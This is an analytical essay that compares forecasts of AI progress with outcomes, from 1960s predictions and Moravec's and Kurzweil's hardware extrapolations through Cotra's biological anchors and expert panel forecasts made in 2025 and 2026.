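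When Steinhardt published his forecasts in July 2022, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%. He estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have reached 74.2%, so adding up known improvements would have produced a higher forecast. Hypermind's forecasters had another month to revise their answers, but the result still fell far outside the range they predicted. Steinhardt's method is an inside view, and it did well here because the question looked only a year ahead and the likely sources of improvement were already public. Two successes are limited evidence, and the method would be much harder to apply to 2040.

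### What researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked each group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone they called high-level machine intelligence.

In 2016, the combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2022 survey the date was 2059, only two years earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a date of 2047 for the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than a slightly revised figure for 2022. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. One year of visible progress changed the forecast more than the previous six years had, even though those six years included GPT-3 and the first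 good image generators.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 tasks included in both moved earlier by an average of only about one year. If researchers had changed their minds mainly about how fast AI was learning specific skills, these dates should have moved more.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than anything that happened between surveys. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the combined forecast was 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines could also do every job. The gap is a good reason not to treat either date as a settled opinion about when AI will automate work.

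The milestones from 2016 provide a better test because many of them have been reached. Researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by about 2024, and OpenAI's Codex was doing so in 2021. They expected AI to write essays good enough for high marks in a high school history class around 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by 2023. Their largest known error was on the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, where they expected AI to match the best entrants in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90.

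Some milestones took longer than expected. In 2016 researchers expected that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee, but no robot could by then. As with Steinhardt's benchmarks, people underestimated the speed of progress in language and mathematics, but not in every area.

### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, after several years of rapid progress and many benchmark results, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some background in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

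The table gives the best scores at the start of 2025, including those of OpenAI's newly announced o3 model where it held the record. RE-Bench tests machine learning research, on a scale where a human expert's solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real software, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath tests extremely hard mathematics. Revenue is the combined annual rate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

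| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

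These forecasts were much better than those for 2022. Two of the five benchmark medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. On Cybench, where the median was furthest off, some respondents reasoned from how difficult the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

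Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, as it had recently, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even a threefold rise from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion, more than a third too low. Respondents who extrapolated the recent trend missed the acceleration, even though they probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else did.

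Forecasters also overestimated public concern. Some expected AI to visibly affect jobs during 2025 and voters to respond, but the share who named technology as the country's main problem hardly rose. The forecasters predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than the public's reaction.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy in the persuasion tournament also had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought the rest of the century would be. Accuracy on forecasts a year or two ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

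### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted that AI progress would accelerate and made numerical predictions along the way. In early 2026, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each prediction a pace score, where 1 means progress exactly as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

In the nine months after publication, progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, equivalent to about six months in the scenario. That figure depends on the group's decision to average within each subject first, which it made because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The group also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to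 win users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. Those grades are less reliable because the group was grading its own predictions and the descriptions left more room for interpretation.

The scenario's steepest acceleration came in 2027, when AI went from fully automating programming to superintelligence, so the results for 2025 tested only the period before it. The group still used those results to adjust its dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing and staff slowed as the group expected. Within the same year, the group moved its forecasts earlier again because of METR's report on Anthropic. A scenario can be too fast for its first nine months without being too fast overall, but nine months at 65% of the pace did not indicate the speedup that followed.

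Over a slightly longer period, most forecasts of AI progress were too slow. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. Todd's own 2025 article, which critics had accused of repeating company hype, also underestimated progress. These results all come from one period in which AI progress sped up, so they can't show that company leaders would be the best guides if it slowed down.

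### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists to forecast the longest time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, rather than the usual 50%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

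The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. AI had passed the public's median and come close to the other two medians with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median almost exactly matches the long-run trend. If 80% horizons double as quickly as 50% horizons, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it reaches 7.6 hours. Like Cotra in January, most of the panel forecast close to the slower pace. From METR's May figure, even the slower trend reaches nearly 7 hours by the end of the year, and the faster one reaches about 14.

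The panel's longer-term forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours some time in 2030 would take about one and a quarter doublings, each lasting about 2.4 to 3.2 years. Past doublings took seven months or less. If the seven-month trend continued from the level METR measured in May, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

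Damping a trend this much would be reasonable if there were signs it was ending, or if most similar trends had soon faded. Medians from two separate questions can also be inconsistent with each other, since the median respondent may be a different person on each question. But the experts who accepted the long-run trend for eight months seem to have mostly abandoned it after that.

For broad automation, the institute asked about AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

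Those years don't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so the overall 50% date is roughly 2057. That is close to the researchers' answer in 2016, although the definitions differ and the panel's excludes physical work, which should make its date earlier.

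The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about real events and compares them with superforecasters' answers from 2024. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the panel expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

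In October 2025 the best AI on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended this trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The panel's much later dates are not yet wrong, because it forecast when AI would beat superforecasters, not when it would match them. Superforecasters last answered the test's questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would score on newer ones. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

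## How long-range AI forecasts have scored

The tournament questions that now have answers covered only a few years. Forecasts of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave passed long ago. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early forecasts to their original sources and found that later writers often made them sound bolder than they were.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1960 essay that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." (The forecast is often dated to 1965, when a book reprinted the essay.) He was predicting what machines would be able to do, and he still expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. His deadline passed more than 45 years ago, and machines still can't do all the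 work that people can.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He had about four years of results to base his forecast on. In 1956 he and Allen Newell had demonstrated a program that proved theorems in logic, and other programs were learning to play board games.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was wrong. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him making a better-known prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. That was also wrong, but Minsky denied saying it, and the article has enough mistakes to make his denial plausible (for example, it calls Alan Turing "Ronald"), so the 1967 prediction is the fairer one to score.

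The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine smarter than any person in about 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years later than his first date.

All three had only a few years of AI research to learn from, and they also tracked the wrong indicators. Many early researchers believed that understanding how people play great chess would mean understanding human thought. Chess programs kept improving, and in 1997 one beat the world champion. But a forecaster with 40 years of data on chess would still have had little idea when a machine could hold a conversation.

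In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group, though rarely quoted, was right, because no such machine existed by 2022.

### Computing costs and the brain

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, was working on computer vision in the early 1970s. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that researchers lacked the theory. Moravec's mainframe couldn't process images in real time, and he concluded that AI would have to wait for faster machines. If he was right, a forecaster could forecast AI from a long and well-measured trend, the falling cost of computing.

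Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying these figures gives the requirement for a whole brain:

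100 × 1,000,000 × 10 × 100,000 = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second

He then plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. That amount doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year by the late 1990s. At that pace, a $1,000 computer would match the brain in the 2020s.

The retina calculation is crude, but a large error in it moves the forecast date by only a few years. If computing per dollar doubles every year, underestimating the brain's computing power a hundredfold makes the forecast less than seven years too early. Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his own estimate rose a hundredfold, from 10<sup>12</sup> in 1974 to 10<sup>14</sup> in the 1990s.

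His assumptions about spending mattered more. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble enough computing in ten years. By the end of the decade he thought it would take about 20 years with the kind of effort that goes into nuclear weapons. Nobody funded either effort. In 1998 he assumed AI would have to wait until a $1,000 machine was powerful enough, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. AI companies have since spent more than $100 million to train a single model, which makes sense because they can run copies of it for millions of customers.

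The hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary operations a second, and several times as many at the lower precision that AI programs use. Moravec expected intelligence to come later than cheap hardware. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of data but made a more aggressive forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 around 2023. The Nvidia card delivered between 1/200 and 1/25 of that per dollar, depending on numerical precision. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, roughly its pace since the mid-2000s, closing the gap will take another 12 to 19 years.

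Kurzweil's data went back to 1910, so too short a record can't explain his miss. His Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives doubling times of three years up to 1950, two years up to 1966 and one year by the time of writing. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but it grew.

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's public bet on a much harder version, with two-hour interviews, is still open.

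### Legg's forecast of 2028

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given nearly the same date for more than 20 years. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and combined this with what neuroscientists had learned about how the brain learns. He estimated that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025, with an average date of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

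One reader replied that Legg's range was so narrow that he needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Two years later Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He had kept the middle of his forecast and moved the late end considerably later.

His interim forecasts were close but a little early. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020, and one did in 2022. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic learned abilities in vision, sound, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text and a robot arm but not sound, came out in 2022.

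In Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg explains why he linked computing to intelligence. He reasoned that growing supplies of computing and data would increase the value of algorithms that could use them, so people would look for such algorithms and probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Developers can now do this, which is better evidence for his reasoning than his forecast date, which hasn't arrived yet.

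Shane Legg still gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his forecast now refers to an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. An AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. The lower standard is close to the one he described in 2023, but his 2009 forecast said only "roughly human level", so people may disagree about whether the 2009 forecast came true.

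### Hanson's survey of researchers

Robin Hanson, who used growth modes to forecast a much faster economy, also collected evidence that AI was a long way off. He asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists 15 usable answers he gathered between 2012 and 2017. Nine were between 5% and 10%.

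A field that covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away. Four of the nine answers that mentioned a change of pace reported that progress was speeding up.

The answers on language now look the least accurate. Claire Cardie, who works on natural language processing, put progress at 20% in 2013, which implies another 80 years. Henry Kautz said 10% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, though he thought progress was accelerating. The answers on robotics look much better. Aaron Dollar put progress on robotic grasping at less than 1% in 2014, and robots still handle everyday objects clumsily.

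Hanson's respondents had to judge distance on an undefined scale. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, thought such forecasts were unreliable because computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and because researchers he knew disagreed completely about which new results were impressive. He preferred to track underlying quantities such as the size and cost of AI models, much as someone can use a thermometer to predict when water will boil before any bubbles appear.

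Karnofsky mentioned that AI might learn to do everything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. He thought forecasting from this would be confusing. METR later built its time horizon measure on a similar idea.

### How biological anchors work

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a human-level mind, but training one takes more. By Moravec's estimate, a brain performs about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 30 years. OpenAI used roughly that much to train GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3 was far less capable than a 30-year-old person.

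In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She compared the training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, and the largest is all the computing done by every nervous system in the history of evolution. Between them are estimates for an artificial network about as powerful as the brain:

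training computing = computing per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the uncertain one. An AI that has to work for 12 days before it finds out whether it did well needs a million times as much computing as one that can learn from one-second examples. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. Its median was about 12 orders of magnitude above the computing OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

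She then forecast how quickly developers would cover that distance, using three trends:

effective computing = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest national economy. She expected algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a method needs for a given result, to improve by about 30% a year. Her combined forecast had a median date of about 2053.

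### The error in algorithmic progress

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare the Bio Anchors assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Spending and hardware prices came close to the forecasts. Algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year, or threefold, compared with a forecast of 30%.

Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over six years, the assumed rate gives a 2,200-fold increase, while the actual rate gives a 1.5-million-fold one. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest came from companies running each training job for longer, which the model did not include.

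We can see how much this matters by dividing the 12 orders of magnitude by a constant growth rate, starting in 2020.

| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective computing per year | Distance covered by |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cotra's 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| 70% a year, the rate in her main source | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| 200% a year, with the other errors corrected too | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

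Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date was 2030.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the efficiency of matching AlexNet improved by about 70% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but nobody could yet practice on transformative AI. About a third of her error came from this adjustment and two-thirds from the data.

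A longer data window would not have fixed the estimate. Cotra also cited a 21-year record of optimization software, in which efficiency improved by about 90% a year, and a 2013 review of six other fields, where the range was roughly 25% to 90%, all far below 200%. The estimate was too low because it measured progress toward matching AlexNet, an old and increasingly easy target. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the companies building the largest models were working on hard ones.

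Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist soon noticed this and complained that such an elaborate forecast depended on a few rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety group Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some important rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

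By contrast, dropping the anchors that critics found strangest would barely have changed the median, because the very high and very low ones roughly canceled out.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Later evidence supported the direction of both changes, though both look too small. But transformative AI has not arrived, so Astral Codex Ten judges the original 2053 date against what forecasters expect today. If progress stalled for 20 years, 2053 would look like a good forecast again.

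### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 95 predictions to test the common belief that experts always put human-level AI about 20 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

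Armstrong and Sotala have agreed that their comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

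When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the person's field, 54% of researchers working on general AI chose a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. He saw a cluster in all but the last group, but the groups clearly differ, and only 36% of all predictions fell in that range.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short predictions fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, of which three were for 10 years and only one was for 30. If failed predictions look the same as the full set, people must have changed how far ahead they predict.

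AI Impacts considers the evidence weak that forecasters always place AI a fixed number of years ahead, but it found that predictions from before and after 2000 were spread over similar distances into the future. A date that never gets closer suggests that forecasters are ignoring events, but it can also be reasonable. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already arrived, will always put the median arrival date 23 years ahead. Davidson's base rates produce much the same pattern.

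### Scores for each approach

The next table sets out the main forecasts by the evidence behind them. For Hanson's survey, the prediction is his extrapolation from the answers.

| Forecaster | Year | Data used | Prediction | Outcome to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | About 4 years of early programs | Machines can do any human work by 1980 | Wrong |
| Minsky | 1967 | About 11 years of early programs | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Wrong |
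| Moravec | 1998 | Computing costs since 1900, size of the brain | Brain-scale hardware for $1,000 in the 2020s | About right |
| Moravec | 1999 | The same | Robots start to rival people by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing costs in the twentieth century, size of the brain | Brain-scale hardware for $1,000 around 2023 | 25 to 200 times too high |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The same | Turing test by 2029 | Short versions passed, long one open |
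| Legg | 2009 | 50 years of supercomputers, neuroscience | Human-level AI between 2018 and 2036, average 2028 | Open |
| Hanson's survey | 2012–17 | 20 years of progress as researchers judged it | At least a century to human level | Open, but much too slow on language |
| Cotra | 2020 | Trends in computing and algorithms, biological anchors | Transformative AI around 2053 | Open, but effective computing grew much faster |

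Long computing trends may have produced better forecasts than either the short-lived enthusiasm of the 1960s or base rates drawn from centuries or millennia. The early enthusiasts were wrong, and Hanson's estimate of a century looks far too long. Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance by 2036 also looks low, while Legg's date seems entirely possible.

But it is too early to score any of the headline dates based on computing trends. In 2009, Legg gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving by 2030, while Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived in 2037, Legg's original 90% range will have been wrong.

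These forecasts also differ widely. Legg and Cotra both relied on the growth of computing, but their central dates were about 2028 and 2053. Because the method's result depends so much on the other assumptions, a correct 2028 forecast would be only partial evidence that the method works.

These forecasts also shouldn't be counted as separate successes. Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001 after reading a book by Kurzweil, who was using the same sort of computing data as Moravec. If they were all correct that computing was the main obstacle, they shared one good idea.

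We also tend to remember forecasters whose dates now look interesting. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the list Armstrong and Sotala used, public predictions give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People with startling views are more likely to publish them. A fair test of forecasts based on computing trends would include everyone who extrapolated those trends, along with Moravec's hopes for the 1980s and 1990s.

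The length of the data window explains less of the differences between forecasts than it seems to. Hanson's respondents looked back 20 years, and their answers implied a wait of centuries. Over roughly the same period, from 1993 to 2012, the speed of the fastest supercomputer increased about 300,000-fold, and someone who extrapolated that growth would have expected enormous changes in AI. Very old data don't always produce slow forecasts either. Roodman's curve through 12,000 years of economic output reaches infinity only two years after Kurzweil's predicted date for the singularity.

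Choosing the right variable mattered more, and forecasters could not make that choice by looking at a chart. Armstrong and Sotala objected that faster computers are grounds for predicting human-level AI only if no major new insight is needed. McCarthy's view in the 1970s that theory was the obstacle was reasonable, and researchers did have to invent new methods before they could make good use of large computers. Legg's argument that cheap computing would lead people to those methods now looks right, but in 2001 he had little else to go on.

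### What they implied for 2026

If Simon's and Minsky's forecasts had been right, machines would have been able to do almost any human work for decades. Legg's forecast implied nearly even odds that human-level AI would exist by the end of 2026. Cardie's answer to Hanson implied that, if progress continued at the same pace, language processing would now be about a third of the way to human ability. Cotra's assumptions allowed for rapid improvement, but for less than a six-hundredth of the growth in effective computing that took place.

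AI in late 2026 is well ahead of Cotra's and Hanson's forecasts in mathematics, programming and language. But in October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI may already meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI, depending on how strictly someone reads "the cognitive tasks most people typically do".

Moravec's forecast is harder to score because he got the order wrong. He expected robots to reach the level of a mouse around 2020 and a monkey around 2030, and to reason like people only after that. But machines proved famous theorems before any robot could climb and grasp like a monkey. Simon came closer to the right order in 1960, when he listed rough physical work among the jobs where people would keep their advantage longest.
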